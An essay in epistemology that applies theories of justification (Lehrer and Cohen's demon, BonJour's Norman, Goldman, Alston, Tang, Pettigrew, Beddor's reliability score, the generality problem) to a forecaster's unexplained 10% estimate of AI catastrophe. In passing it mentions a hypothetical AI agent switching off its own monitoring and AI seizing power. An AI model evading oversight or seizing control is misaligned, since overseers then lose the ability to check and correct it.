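Lehrer and Cohen's "new evil demon problem" (1983) is an argument for internalism based on a case like the brain in a vat. A demon deceives someone whose experiences are just like yours. Simple reliabilism implies that the victim's beliefs are unjustified, yet they seem as justified as yours. The obvious explanation is that you both have the same evidence.

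Less extreme deceptions produce the same intuition. *The Demon That Makes Us Go Mental* gives the example of Claire, who collects ancient artefacts and remembers her dealers as honest, but some are notorious scam artists, and her Viking ring is a replica. Her belief that the ring is genuine seems no less justified than it would be if the dealers were honest and the ring were real. A forecaster could be in Claire's position if AI companies had doctored the incident reports she relied on. An internalist would say her 10% forecast was as justified as that of a forecaster with the same thoughts and undoctored reports.

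Externalists mostly reply that the victim is blameless but not justified, or has some other merit that people mistake for justification. Beddor objects that if the victim seems to be sipping coffee, it doesn't seem right for her to believe that she isn't, or to suspend judgement, which suggests that she is believing as she should. There is also little independent evidence that people confuse being justified with being blameless. Some reliabilists instead judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions, where the victim's eyesight would be reliable. Goldman himself distinguished two ideas of justification in 1988, one requiring that a belief come from suitable methods and the other requiring only that it be faultless.

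The demon case supports a forecaster's justification only if her estimate fits her evidence, as the victim's belief that there is coffee fits every appearance of coffee. It does not support a forecaster who chose 10 because it is a round number.

### How much of the estimate is like Norman's belief

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate would find BonJour's questions hard to answer. If she thinks she has a feel for how likely an AI catastrophe is, what reason does she have to think so? If she doesn't think so, why does she keep the number? She can't trace how she arrived at it, and she has no confirmed results to point to.

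But Norman has nothing else to go on. His belief turns up without even an image of the President in New York. The forecaster has read the arguments, knows something about how AI systems fail, and has heard what critics say. This makes her more like the expert bird watcher, and either kind of internalist should agree that she has evidence bearing on the question. She also can't follow BonJour's advice the way Norman can, by dropping the belief and having no view on the question. Even if she declines to announce a number, she will have to treat the risk as high or low when she makes any decision that depends on it, and an estimate of 1% needs support as much as one of 10% does.

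Her evidence may still support some worry, but not that much. Suppose that the reasons she can find on reflection would take a sensible person to 3%, and a feeling she can't account for takes her the rest of the way to 10%. In odds, 3% is 3 to 97 and 10% is 10 to 90, which is about 3.6 times higher. So she is treating the feeling as if it were 3.6 times as likely to occur in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. That is quite modest, and a mentalist could easily suppose that the support comes from reading she has forgotten. But if a forecaster starts from the same 3% and ends at 90%, her odds have gone up 291-fold. Very few kinds of evidence are that strong, and it would be strange to have such evidence and be unable to say anything about it.

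A forecaster at 90% may start with stronger reasons than these, and the more of her estimate they explain, the less she resembles Norman. A forecaster who can't explain her 10% and one who can't explain her 90% therefore shouldn't get the same verdict, even if both say only that the number seems right. An access internalist would probably ask the forecaster at 10% to lower her estimate somewhat, and would think the one at 90% was relying mostly on a hunch.

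### Would a real power have shown itself?

Goldman replied to BonJour in 1986 that Norman has evidence that he lacks the power. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that he often had beliefs he couldn't explain, and that they usually turned out to be true when he checked them. Since this hasn't happened, he should conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant. So Norman has a defeater, information that removes a justification he would otherwise have. Truetemp has one too, because he knows how unlikely it is that anyone has put a thermometer in his head.

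Beddor finds this attractive and tests it on Baby Norman, who sees his mother, hears the dog, and believes by reliable clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young for a lack of confirmed results to be evidence against his clairvoyance. If Goldman has correctly identified the problem with adult Norman's belief, the baby's belief should not have that problem, and Beddor is inclined to say that it is justified. Some philosophers think it is still less justified than the baby's beliefs from sight and hearing. Beddor doesn't share that intuition, but notes that one could accept it and still agree that the adult's belief is less justified than the baby's.

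The reply creates a problem for reliabilists, because it makes justification depend on what Norman should conclude from evidence he is ignoring. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) illustrates the problem with two people who measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer. Una takes one reading and believes it. Bianca does the same, then takes a second reading that conflicts with the first and ignores it. Bianca's belief now seems unjustified, yet she and Una would both be wrong only if the first reading were wrong. Reliabilists have to explain how evidence that had no effect on Bianca's belief can make it unjustified. An internalist can say that Bianca has more evidence than Una and that her evidence as a whole doesn't support her belief.

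Goldman's argument depends on how likely it is that a real power would have shown itself. Suppose, very generously, that Norman starts out 50% confident that he is clairvoyant, and that a real power would have had a 95% chance of producing noticeable successes by now. Having seen none, he should lower his confidence to just under 5% (0.05/1.05). A forecaster who can judge the risk of AI catastrophe would have had far fewer chances to discover her ability. If there was only a 10% chance that it would have shown in checked results by now, seeing no such results should lower her confidence only from 50% to about 47% (0.9/1.9). In this respect she is like Baby Norman. The lack of successes would be stronger evidence against her ability if it should also show in forecasts she could check, such as forecasts of next year's AI accidents. But the lack of successes gives her no reason to trust herself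 either, because it leaves her close to where she started, and 50% may be far too generous a starting point.

She may have other defeaters. If she once gave a high chance of disaster by a date that has passed, she is a little like Casper, whose own tests of his clairvoyance failed. If she knows how many other people have wrongly predicted the end of the world, she is more like Maud. Many of them were presumably as sure as she is and could not have told by introspection that they were mistaken. Nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of extinction, so the fairest evidence comes from failed predictions of disasters that would have left survivors.

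Those failures count much more against confident predictions. Suppose ten people each gave a 10% chance to a different, unrelated disaster. If their forecasts were accurate, there was a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the disasters would happen, so it would count little against them if none did. If they had each said 90%, that chance would have been one in ten billion. So the failure of past prophets is a serious problem for a forecaster who arrives at 90% by a similar route, and a fairly mild one for a forecaster who arrives at 10%.

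The forecaster could reply that she reached her estimate in a different way. A defeater can itself be defeated. In Beddor's example, a visitor to an exhibition sees a red sculpture, and a member of staff tells her that it is a white one under red lights. The curator then explains that the staff member is thinking of a different exhibit, and the visitor regains at least some of her justification. The forecaster would likewise need good evidence that she forms her estimates in a better way than the people who wrongly predicted doom. She can point to her reading and her experience with AI systems, which is more than Maud has. But if she can't say how they led to the number, she will find it hard to show that it came from them and not from the kind of dread that misled the others.

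## Positions that ask for both reliability and reasons

Several philosophers think that a justified belief needs both a reason in the believer's mind and a reliable link between that reason and the truth. Their theories suit a forecaster who has read widely about AI, gives 10%, and can't say how her reading led to that number. She clearly has some grounds, but it is uncertain whether they support 10%.

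### Reasons that the believer need not vouch for

William Alston proposed one such theory in his 1988 paper "An Internalist Externalism". He held that a justified belief must rest on an adequate ground. The ground must be something the believer could fairly easily become aware of by reflecting, such as an experience or another belief. It is adequate if it makes the belief likely to be true, whether or not the believer can tell that it does. Alston thought that people who demand more confuse being justified in a belief with being justified in thinking that the belief is justified.

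The forecaster has an accessible ground if she can recall the incidents and arguments that worry her. These must support her 10% credence, but she doesn't have to show that they do. Supporting that credence presumably means that catastrophe follows about one time in ten when the signs are like these. Nour's belief about her host rests on cues she can't recover, so she seems to have no accessible ground, unless her uneasy impression of the host counts as one.

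In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Zalabardo (2017) holds that knowledge, at least, requires more than this. Suppose someone sees litmus paper turn red and concludes that a substance is an acid, but trusts litmus only because of a pattern in some tea leaves. The red paper is an accessible ground and does indicate acid, yet the belief seems to fall short. Alston could answer that the belief also rests on the tea leaves, which makes its whole ground poor. The forecaster relies on nothing as bad as tea leaves, but she has no idea why the incidents she remembers should add up to 10%. Alston and Zalabardo would disagree about how much that matters.

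Juan Comesaña's theory is similar, but he states it in terms of processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts a belief as justified if the believer bases it on evidence and forming that belief on that evidence is a type of process that is reliable in the actual world. If the evidence includes other beliefs, they must be justified too, and the process need only be conditionally reliable. On this theory, Norman's belief is unjustified because he has no evidence about where the President is. Comesaña also hopes his theory will help with the generality problem, since it specifies which process has to be reliable.

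The theory helps less with the forecaster than with a bird watcher, who judges that a bird is a woodpecker on much the same evidence hundreds of times. The forecaster has formed an estimate from her particular fifteen years of reading only once. To apply the theory, someone would have to ask how well people do with evidence like hers, and deciding what counts as "like hers" brings back the generality problem.

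Comesaña follows Feldman and Conee in taking evidence to consist of mental states, but this doesn't settle which mental states count. Beddor suggests that a mental state gives a person a reason for a belief if some reliable process available to that person would tend to produce the belief from that state. This answer uses only concepts that reliabilists already accept. On this view, the incident reports give the forecaster a reason for 10% if a reliable process available to her leads from them to roughly 10%. She might have this reason without using it, as Mike Ditka did when he expected the Bears to win.

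Beddor's definition also suggests what Bianca did wrong when she ignored her second thermometer reading from Mars. A reliable process available to her would have used that reading to produce a different belief about the temperature, so she had a reason against her belief even though it didn't affect her. But the definition makes it hard for people to tell what reasons they have. The forecaster can list everything she has read, but whether the list contains a reason for a forecast of 10% depends on a fact about reliability that she can't look up.

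Goldman himself moved towards a combined theory in 2011. In a simple version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer's total evidence now supports it. For example, one researcher may have got a figure of 10% from a careful study and another from a sensational video, and both may have forgotten the source. Feldman and Conee would treat them alike because their present evidence is the same. The combined theory distinguishes them because only the first got the figure in a reliable way.

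A position that requires both reliability and reasons is open to every dispute about either. If evidence is limited to what Nour can access by reflection, she is again unjustified, however good her sensitivity is.

Ernest Sosa, who is mainly concerned with knowledge, distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. A person has animal knowledge if a belief is correct because of a competence, which is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent judgement that the belief came about in this way. A credence of 0.1 can't be correct in the way a belief can, so the nearest equivalent of animal knowledge would be an estimate that is accurate because the forecaster is good at judging such things. She could have that and still lack the equivalent of reflective knowledge.

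Process reliabilists press Sosa on what a competence is. If it is a general ability in some subject, a researcher could have it without using it. She might be superb at predicting which AI systems will misbehave in testing and yet base her estimate of the chance of catastrophe on dread. If it is an ability to get things right by a particular method, it is hardly different from a reliable process. The second reading clearly suits the forecaster's case better, because her expertise supports her 10% estimate only if it produced that estimate.

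### Iceberg epistemology

These theories do little for a forecaster who cannot find her grounds by reflection, unless they drop the requirement that she be able to find them. Henderson and Horgan (2000, *Iceberg epistemology*) drop it for most of what supports a belief. On their account, the states that people can reach and put into words are only part of what matters to justification, and people must also rely on processing that is sensitive to information they could not articulate.

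Horgan (2012) gives four conditions for this hidden support. The background information must contribute to the total evidence for the belief, be implicit in the standing structure of the person's mind, remain implicit while the belief is forming, and still help to cause the belief. The first and last conditions matter most here, because together they require the same information to be both a good reason and a cause.

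Horgan argues that human beings couldn't manage otherwise. Almost anything a person knows might bear on a new question, and nobody can go through it all item by item to see what does. Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem. Potrč (2023), in *Barvna osvetlitev* ("chromatic illumination"), borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a man making himself a midnight snack. To end up with a sandwich and a beer, the man has to rely on many facts that he never thinks about. Likewise, a researcher who reads that an AI agent switched off its own monitoring may or may not be alarmed, depending on what she knows about how people train such agents, how often the press exaggerates and what happened in similar incidents. She would not consult these things one at a time, and probably could not list them all afterwards.

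An externalist could agree with all of this so far, but the position also claims that the background shows up in experience. Potrč compares this to a Toulouse-Lautrec painting of people at the Moulin Rouge, whose faces are coloured by lamps outside the picture. He also describes a joke drawing of a "French army knife" on which every tool is a corkscrew. People who laugh at it rely on what they know about Swiss army knives and on stereotypes about French soldiers and wine, without first running through any of this. Henderson, Horgan and colleagues (2022), in *The Supervenient Causal Efficacy of Chromatically Illuminated Conscious Experience*, describe the phenomenon as a conscious appreciation of background information, and of its relevance to the task at hand, without any conscious state that represents them.

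This gives a mentalist a way, missing earlier, to count forgotten incident reports as evidence while leaving out a repressed memory. The reports affect how the evidence strikes the forecaster now. Potrč puts an unconscious layer below the one where this happens. Its effects seem to come from nowhere, and he treats them as causes, not reasons. Norman's belief about the President is a good example. A forecaster whose 10% forecast seems to fit everything she knows about AI is in a better position than Norman, and so has some justification that she can't put into words.

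It is the most developed defence of unstated grounds that doesn't rest on reliability alone. I don't think it can settle whether a particular forecaster is justified, though, and one of Potrč's own examples suggests why. He retells a slip of the tongue from Freud, in which a young man means to ask a woman whether he may accompany her (*begleiten*) but blends the word with the one for "insult" (*beleidigen*). Here too a hidden background colours what happens, but it isn't evidence for anything. Dread could colour a forecaster's estimate in the same way, and she might be unable to tell from her experience that it was dread and not knowledge.

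Potrč holds that a person can be justified even if their cognitive system contains biases. He also thinks that people should stick to their considered impressions when their peers disagree. If two well-read researchers give estimates of 1% and 60%, each would then be right to keep their own. That may be a fair account of what each can reasonably think, but it does not help an official who has to plan around one number.

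### Is "expert hunch about AI" on anyone's list?

On Goldman's approved-list theory, people judge a belief by whether its source resembles a process they already trust or distrust. They compile their lists by observing which processes tend to produce true beliefs. Most people's lists don't include Norman's clairvoyance, but they do include extra-sensory perception as a distrusted process, so people judge him unjustified even after a philosopher has told them that his power is perfectly reliable. The demon's victim uses sight, which people trust, so they judge the victim justified even though sight never works in the demon's world.

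Nobody can have put expert hunches about AI catastrophe on a list in this way, because nobody has seen any of them turn out right or wrong. They can get on the list only by resembling something already on it, and since they resemble both expert judgement and guesswork, two listeners can reach opposite verdicts. Neither listener has much of an argument for preferring one comparison to the other.

One could say that each person is right by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view on which the sentence "her estimate is justified" is true if the process behind the estimate is on the speaker's list. Two people who seem to disagree about the forecaster then don't contradict each other, which is hard to believe. On another version, the truth of the sentence depends on the list of whoever is assessing it, so the two do disagree, but there is no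 neutral verdict. Either version would explain much of the public argument about catastrophe estimates. But to know whether their own list is any good, a person has to look at how such hunches turn out.

### Brandom's argument

Robert Brandom argued in 1998 that people are seldom reliable without also having a reason. Suppose the pottery expert has learned that her verdicts nearly always agree with the laboratory's. She can't name a feature that shows a sherd is Toltec, but she can say that she is inclined to call it Toltec and is usually right about such things. An internalist can accept this as an ordinary argument with two premises. To find a case that only a reliabilist can explain, one has to imagine someone who is reliable and convinced of her verdicts but doesn't believe that she is reliable. Brandom calls this super blindsight, after blindsight patients, who can guess correctly about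 objects they report not seeing.

Brandom accepts that people with super blindsight can have knowledge, but argues that such knowledge without reasons can only be a fringe phenomenon. In a community where nobody could ever give a reason, nobody could use a belief as a premise or reach one as a conclusion. Its members would respond to their surroundings as a thermometer does, and he doesn't think that would amount to having beliefs.

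Freedman (2008), in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight*, accepts everything except the last step, since something that cannot be universal can still be common. In Freedman's example, a survivor of sexual violence may be right that her husband is violent, and believe it because of what he did, even though trauma has blocked her memory of it. Even if she remembers, she may not see herself as a reliable judge in a society that routinely denies how common such violence is. Because such violence is very common, Freedman thinks that knowledge of this kind is ordinary.

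The example seems to me to defeat the claim that such cases are rare, and the point about other people's attitudes applies well beyond it. A researcher whose colleagues laugh at her worries about AI may stop thinking of herself as a good judge even though her judgment is no worse. One whom everyone admires may come to think, without any evidence, that she is usually right.

Zalabardo objects that Brandom's argument shows at most that people can usually offer some reason, which is much easier than having a good one. Someone might see a neighbour drinking from a glass, rightly believe that it is water, and explain that the neighbour never touches alcohol. In fact the neighbour drinks heavily, and this is her first glass of water in years. The belief is true and comes with a reason, but it isn't knowledge, because the reason is false. Zalabardo requires that the reason be true and support the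 belief, and that the person have proper grounds for accepting it and for thinking that it supports the belief. Many beliefs that come with a reason may not meet all these requirements.

A forecaster who publishes an unexplained 10% and thinks of herself as a good judge of AI therefore has a reason, the same one as the pottery expert's, but she has no laboratory to check her judgments against. Her premise would have to be that when she gives 10% to such things, about one in ten of them happens, and she can't have learned that from AI catastrophes. If she learned it from other events, they may not be similar enough. An internalist might not require the premise to be true, since a person can be justified by a reason that turns out to be false, but would still require her to have grounds for it.

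A forecaster who says her number is a wild guess doesn't offer even this reason. If she happened to be reliable, she would resemble people with super blindsight, except that she lacks their conviction.

### Where the two sides agree

Brandom also holds that to say someone knows something is to attribute a belief to her, treat her as entitled to it, and endorse it oneself. Reliability can supply the entitlement. The hatchery owner reasons that the sexer calls this chick male and is nearly always right, so the chick is male. This is an ordinary inference, and it gives the owner a reason for the belief even if the sexer has none.

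On either theory of justification, an official deciding whether to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% needs evidence that she is reliable. A reliabilist will tell the official to find out whether the process behind the estimate is reliable, because on that view a reliable process is what justifies a belief. An internalist will tell the official to find a reason for accepting the number. The forecaster can offer only that it seems right to her, and she can't pass on whatever lies in the background of her mind, so the only reason to take her word is evidence that she gets such things right. The official could study the arguments about AI instead, but would then be forming a new estimate rather than trusting hers.

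The same goes for the forecaster if she starts to wonder whether she should trust herself.

The two sides still disagree about her position before the evidence arrives. Say she gives her 10% in 2026 and good evidence about her reliability turns up in 2031. If it shows that she is reliable, a reliabilist will say that she was justified all along and that people have only now found out. An access internalist will say that she has gained a new reason, and that until then she was entitled only to the estimate her other reasons supported, perhaps 3%. If it shows that she is unreliable, the reliabilist will say that she was never justified, and the internalist will say that her reasons supported what they seemed to support until the new evidence arrived. Comesaña would side with the reliabilist in both cases, given that she had evidence and based her estimate on it. Henderson and Horgan could say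 that she was justified in 2026 by what she had absorbed, provided that it was evidence and not dread.

This affects whether she deserves criticism for publishing the number, but not what the official should have done with it in 2026, when all of them could have given only a conditional answer.

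## How the reliability of a probability is measured, and over which cases

For a reliabilist, a dependable process is one that mostly produces true beliefs, but a forecast of 10% is neither true nor false. A reliabilist about forecasts has to assess the number itself, because the things a person thinks likely may tend to happen even when her probabilities are far off. Tang gives an example in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*. Someone knows that it rains on 90% of days in her city, but every day for a month she gives rain a 51% chance, and every day it rains. She was always right that rain was more likely than not, but her number was much too low.

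### Three accounts that agree

Jeff Dunn proposed in 2015 to measure the reliability of a process by the calibration of the credences it produces. *What is justified credence?* (Pettigrew 2018) explains that these include its credences in both the actual world and nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. The process is reliable if all these credences, taken together, are well calibrated or nearly so. A process doesn't need a track record to be reliable, because its results in nearby worlds count too. Dunn was defining only reliability, and suspected that justification might require more.

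The main objection to measuring reliability by calibration is that a calibrated process can ignore evidence. Tang describes a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days and announces 20% every morning without looking at the latest data. She is perfectly calibrated, but on a day when she has data pointing strongly to rain, her 20% is unjustified. Pettigrew adds that perfect calibration can be even easier, since anyone who gives 50% to every proposition and 50% to its negation achieves it, whatever the facts are.

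Tang therefore starts from the ground of a credence, as Alston did for belief. A credence of 10% is justified if propositions that people believe on that kind of ground are true about 10% of the time, and if the person has no fuller ground for which the figure differs. The second condition rules out the confidence of someone who seems to see an elephant but ignores a memory of having taken a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Tang counts hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. If the only coin in the world were tossed only once, the actual frequency of heads would be 0% or 100%, but 50% could still be the right credence.

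Some events could hardly happen twice, even hypothetically. Tang's example is Darwin's birth in 1809, a date that Ida hears from her biology teacher and believes with 90% confidence. Tang suggests looking at the other claims about Darwin that Ida would believe with the same confidence on her teacher's word. If about 90% of them are true, her credence may well be justified. An AI catastrophe is also a one-off event, so on this account, whether the forecaster's 10% is justified depends on how often other events happen when she would give them 10% in the same way.

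Pettigrew objects to Tang's account with an example. A friend rolls a fair die and tells one listener that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1. He tells another listener that it is 2 or 3, which is equivalent. Both listeners think there is a 50% chance that the number is even, simply because the die is fair, and 50% is also correct given everything they know. But the first listener has an extra ground, that the number is below 4, and on that ground alone the chance is one in three. So on Tang's account only the second listener is justified, which seems arbitrary. To avoid this, Pettigrew separates doxastic justification, which requires the probability to match the ground the person actually used, from propositional justification, which requires it to match all the grounds the person has.

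Pettigrew also thinks that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why anyone should want credences that match frequencies. A credence could match many other quantities, such as the share of people with the same ground who have any opinion on the matter. He starts instead from accuracy. Higher credences in truths are more accurate, and so are lower credences in falsehoods. A credence is justified if, given its ground and the objective probabilities, no other credence would have a noticeably higher expected accuracy. On the usual measures of accuracy, the justified credence equals the objective probability. So all three accounts, once Pettigrew has revised them, agree about which credences are justified.

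Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that all three allow people to be fully justified while breaking the laws of probability. A forecaster might give 10% to extinction on one ground and 8% to "extinction or a comparable disaster" on another, and each number might match its own ground. But the second possibility includes the first, so it can't be less probable. Pettigrew also leaves open what an objective probability is. For the catastrophe forecaster, it would be something like the proportion of nearby worlds with a catastrophe, among those where she has the same grounds.

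### Beddor's reliability score

Beddor's own proposal begins with a set D of possible worlds that are relevantly similar to the actual one. The accuracy of a credence in a given world is 1 minus its Brier score there, so higher is better. A credence's reliability score is its average accuracy across D. If D contains one rainy world and one sunny world, a credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy world and 0.19 in the sunny one, which averages 0.59. A credence of 0.2 in rain has accuracies of 0.36 and 0.96, which averages 0.66.

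Let s be the share of worlds in D in which a catastrophe occurs, and c the forecaster's credence in it. Then the score is

s[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − s)[1 − c²] = 1 − s(1 − s) − (c − s)²

Only the last term depends on the forecaster. It is a squared distance, which is zero when c equals s and lowers the score otherwise. The best credence is therefore the share of D in which the event occurs.

Beddor proves this for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects her own credences to score best. If someone spreads her confidence evenly over the worlds in D and gives none to any other world, the accuracy she expects from a credence is its average accuracy across D, which is its reliability score. Her own credence in catastrophe is s. Because the rule is strictly proper, she expects s to score best, so s has the highest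 reliability score.

If a catastrophe occurs in 10% of the worlds in D, a credence of 0.1 scores 0.910, a credence of 0.01 scores 0.902, and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.750. The table also includes a higher credence and a set D in which catastrophe is ten times rarer.

| Credence in catastrophe | Score if it occurs in 10% of D | Score if it occurs in 1% of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
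| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.198 |

Underestimating the danger tenfold adds only 0.008 to the average Brier score. That is strange for a risk of this size, since the gap between 1% and 10% is 90 times the 0.1 percentage points that Gowers valued at over eight million lives. It happens partly because the Brier score measures differences, not ratios. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a forecaster a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. In the same D, the average penalties are about 0.33 for a credence of 0.1, 0.47 for 0.01 and 0.69 for 0.5. Compared with a credence of 0.1, saying 1% therefore adds about 40% as much to the average penalty as saying 50% does, while under the Brier score it adds 5% as much. Beddor doesn't commit himself to either rule. Both make 0.1 the best credence,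 but they differ a good deal in how heavily they penalize other credences.

A single pass mark would not work either, because scores depend on how often catastrophe occurs. If it occurs in 10% of D, the best possible forecaster scores 0.910. If it occurs in 1%, someone who exaggerates the danger tenfold scores 0.982. Beddor conjectures that the pass mark is the highest score the person can reach on the topic. On this view, if catastrophe occurs in 10% of D, a forecaster who could have settled on 10% would not be justified in saying 1%, however small the difference in score, but one who could do no better than 1% would be.

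Tang had already criticized a similar idea, that a credence is perfectly justified if the person can do no better. In Tang's example, someone knows that q is false, and that q is true if p is, but can't put the two together and so isn't confident that p is false. It would be odd to call her credence perfectly justified just because she can do no better. Beddor asks about justification, not perfect justification, but the worry also applies to forecasting. If everyone is bad at judging the chance of an AI catastrophe, everyone's best effort will still count as justified on this kind of view.

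### Which worlds belong in D

Beddor leaves open whether the relevantly similar worlds are the ones near the actual world or the ones where conditions are normal for using a person's faculties. The choice hardly matters for beliefs about trees and weather, but both readings have problems for AI.

Suppose D consists of nearby worlds. Whether AI causes a catastrophe may depend mostly on how hard it is to control a very capable system, and that difficulty probably couldn't easily have been different. If control is very hard, there may be a catastrophe in nearly all nearby worlds, and if it is easy, in almost none. If there is a catastrophe in all of them, the best credence is 1 and a credence of 0.1 scores 0.19. If there is a catastrophe in none, the best credence is 0 and a credence of 0.1 scores 0.99. A careful forecaster who gave 10% because she couldn't tell how hard control is would then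 score poorly or well depending on something she had no way of knowing.

For 10% to be the best answer, D would have to include worlds in which control is easy and worlds in which it is hard, in about the right proportions. If D includes whichever worlds she can't rule out, it depends on what she knows, and reliability comes close to the internalist's idea of fitting one's evidence.

Normal conditions are no easier to identify. If they are the conditions in which human judgement developed, they include no advanced AI, and the best credence in an AI catastrophe is 0. Beddor also considers counting every possible world and weighting some more than others. The best credence is then the total weight of the worlds with a catastrophe, but somebody still has to justify the weights. On either version, neither the forecaster nor her audience chooses D. The facts are meant to determine D once philosophers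 have settled what "relevantly similar" means, so a forecaster could have the best possible credence without being able to work out that she did.

### Where an estimate starts

Beddor developed his score for priors, the credences people have before they get any evidence. Bayesians hold that people's credences should obey the laws of probability and that people should revise them by conditionalizing, which means adopting the credence they previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true. With plenty of evidence, the starting point hardly matters. If one person starts at 1% and another at 30%, and both get evidence 10,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, both end at about 99% or above. If the evidence is only three times as likely, they end at about 3% and 56%. Direct evidence about AI catastrophe is much more like the second kind, so a good part of any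 estimate will come from the prior.

Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Beddor's counterexample is Ira, who is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese and is consistent about it. Others use a principle of indifference, which spreads confidence evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how they divide up the possibilities. The prior for catastrophe is 50% if they divide the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 75% if they divide it into catastrophe by accident, catastrophe by misuse, an AI seizing power, and none of these.

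Beddor proposes instead that a prior is justified only if its reliability score is high enough. Ira's certainty that the moon is made of cheese fails this test, because that is false in every world much like this one. The best prior spreads probability evenly over the worlds in D, which gives the principle of indifference a definite set of possibilities. This is an attractive philosophical account of what makes a prior justified, but it gives little help to a forecaster deciding whether to start at 1% or 30%.

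Her current estimate of 10% already reflects a great deal of reading about AI, so it is not a prior. Beddor assesses estimates like hers by the process used to revise them, which he scores by the average accuracy of the credences it produces across D. In his example, it is raining in half the worlds and a glance out of the window gives the right answer nine times in ten. Someone who ignores the window and stays at 50% scores 0.75, and someone who moves to 90% or 10% depending on what she sees scores 0.91. A process that always gave the true answer would score 1, but no one can follow it if their evidence looks the same in worlds where the answer differs. Beddor shows that, in ordinary learning situations, the most reliable process among those that respond only to the evidence is to start from the best prior and conditionalize.

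He allows that people often can't do this, and that a rule of thumb may be justified if it is the most reliable process they can use. This could apply to a forecaster who can't explain her number. She is justified in relying on her feel for the subject if it does better than any other method she could use, but not if she would do better by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying, as Carlsmith did.

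### The generality problem

Even with D settled, a reliabilist has to say which process to score. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one nearby. Only a type of process has a success rate, and the process in her eyes and brain belongs to an unlimited number of types. For example, she is using vision, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which people generally do badly.

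Suppose that the person giving 10% is a superforecaster, someone selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and that her estimate is for 2060. Her estimate belongs to several categories of forecast at once. Imagine that events given 10% happen 12% of the time in general, 10% when superforecasters make the forecast, 25% when the subject is AI and 3% when the date is decades away. Her estimate would then be just right if judged as a superforecaster's, far too low if judged as a forecast about AI and far too high if judged as a forecast decades ahead. There is no figure for superforecasters' estimates of unprecedented AI disasters decades ahead.

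Conee and Feldman require a principled rule for choosing the type of belief-forming process, rather than a separate choice for each case. Without such a rule, they say, reliabilism is like the theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races. The rule must also give plausible verdicts without relying on another theory of justification. A reliabilist who sorted beliefs only by whether they are based on adequate evidence would in effect be an evidentialist.

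Goldman's original examples of belief-forming processes, such as good reasoning and guesswork, were types that people recognize without theory. Conee and Feldman object that a belief usually belongs to several of these types, and that each type is too broad. A hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. "Expert forecasting" is just as broad, since it covers forecasts of both next quarter's chip sales and human extinction.

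Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, replies that much of this dispute is empirical. If people mostly agree about how reliable a given belief-forming process is, reliabilists may not need an explicit rule. Olsson thinks that work in cognitive psychology favours the view that people do agree, but that more experiments are needed. People would probably agree about Smith and her tree, but they would be much less likely to agree about a catastrophe estimate.

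Mark Heller suggested that the conversational context determines the relevant type of belief-forming process. Conee and Feldman answer that the speaker may be wrong about how the belief was formed. Someone may dismiss Smith's identification of a bird because she barely saw it, when she recognized it by its song. An official who treats every catastrophe estimate as expert judgement, or as science fiction, could be making the same mistake.

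### Mechanisms, statistics and grounds

Alston thought that each belief comes from one psychological mechanism, which takes certain inputs and produces certain beliefs, and that this mechanism determines the type. Tang applies this idea to Ida. If her mechanism responds to her biology teacher's remarks about Darwin, what her father tells her and the pitch of the teacher's voice are irrelevant. Conee and Feldman reply that several mechanisms are at work at once, some broader than others. Someone who boils a pan of water at sea level is boiling water at that pressure, boiling water, and boiling a liquid, and all three are real physical processes.

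Alston's idea at least directs attention to the right facts about a forecaster. If her 10% estimate comes from a trained sense of how AI systems fail, the relevant cases include her forecasts of ordinary AI accidents. If it comes from dread, they include her forecasts of every other disaster she has dreaded. Real estimates may well come from both, in which case Conee and Feldman's objection applies again.

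*Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) examines a statistical rule that James Beebe proposed in 2004 for choosing the relevant type of process. Beebe starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. He divides them by any feature that affects how often they produce true beliefs, such as good light, until no further division makes a difference. The relevant type is the broadest one that cannot be divided further in this way. He would not divide them by day of the week, because it makes no difference to how well people see.

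Dutant and Olsson prove that Beebe's rule, which selects only uniform types, fails badly. To apply their argument to forecasts, suppose a type contains 100 forecasts of 10%, and ten of the events happen. Those ten forecasts form a narrower type in which the event always happens, and the other 90 form one in which it never does. So the original type isn't uniform, and neither is any other type in which the event happens only some of the time. If Beebe's rule selects any type at all, the event rate within it will be 100% or 0%, so the rule can never count 10% as the correct probability.

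Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe drew on, had avoided this by ignoring divisions that can't be made without referring to the outcome. Dutant and Olsson reply with a version of Smith who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is usually right when she is near maples, and "near maples" doesn't obviously refer to the outcome, but her beliefs still aren't justified. For catastrophe estimates, the corresponding division would be between worlds in which people can control very capable AI and worlds in which they can't. The division greatly affects how often catastrophe follows, so Beebe's rule would take it into account, even though the forecaster may have no idea which kind of world she is in. Finite data also can't verify that a class is uniform, because, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* notes, the requirement covers every possible way of dividing up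 the data.

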